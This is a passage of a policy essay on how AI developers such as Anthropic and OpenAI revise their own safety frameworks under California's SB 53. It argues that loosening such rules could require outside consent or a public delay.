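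The law gives a company considerable freedom to choose and change the rules it must follow. The company can make a material change to its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, cannot widen its authorised change plan without approval.

SB 53 may not cover every promise a company publishes. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore not necessarily breach the company's duty under SB 53 to follow its framework, although a false public statement about the policy might still cause legal trouble.

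### Companies that rewrite their own rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. The first dropped the general commitment to pause, and two of the others revised the threshold for automated research. An optimiser that rewrote the test for accepting its changes this often would not count as bound by that test.

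Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after narrowing it, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. The history therefore does not show that Anthropic simply moves a threshold whenever it gets close to one. Some revisions also strengthened oversight. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews itself.

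Anthropic says it needs the freedom to revise the policy because its tests and safeguards change too quickly for a fixed list written years earlier to remain useful. It also argues that a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace, and lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2025 framework, which allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

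These are good reasons for allowing rules to change, but weaker ones for leaving the decision to the company. In Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The people with the final say over the limits on automated research therefore have much to gain from loosening them. The competitive argument is also hard to test, because each company can cite the others as its reason for not stopping.

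Publishing goals puts some pressure on a company, since outsiders can notice what is missing. Anthropic's policy lists alignment among the areas its safety roadmap will cover, and in November Cheng pointed out that the roadmap had no alignment goal. But the company can decide whether and how to respond to such criticism.

Anthropic writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also plans to propose policies on the speed of AI research. In the meantime, a laboratory could make its own rules harder to weaken by requiring either an outside body's consent to loosen them or a delay of several months in which employees, reviewers and legislators could object. Stricter rules could still take effect at once.
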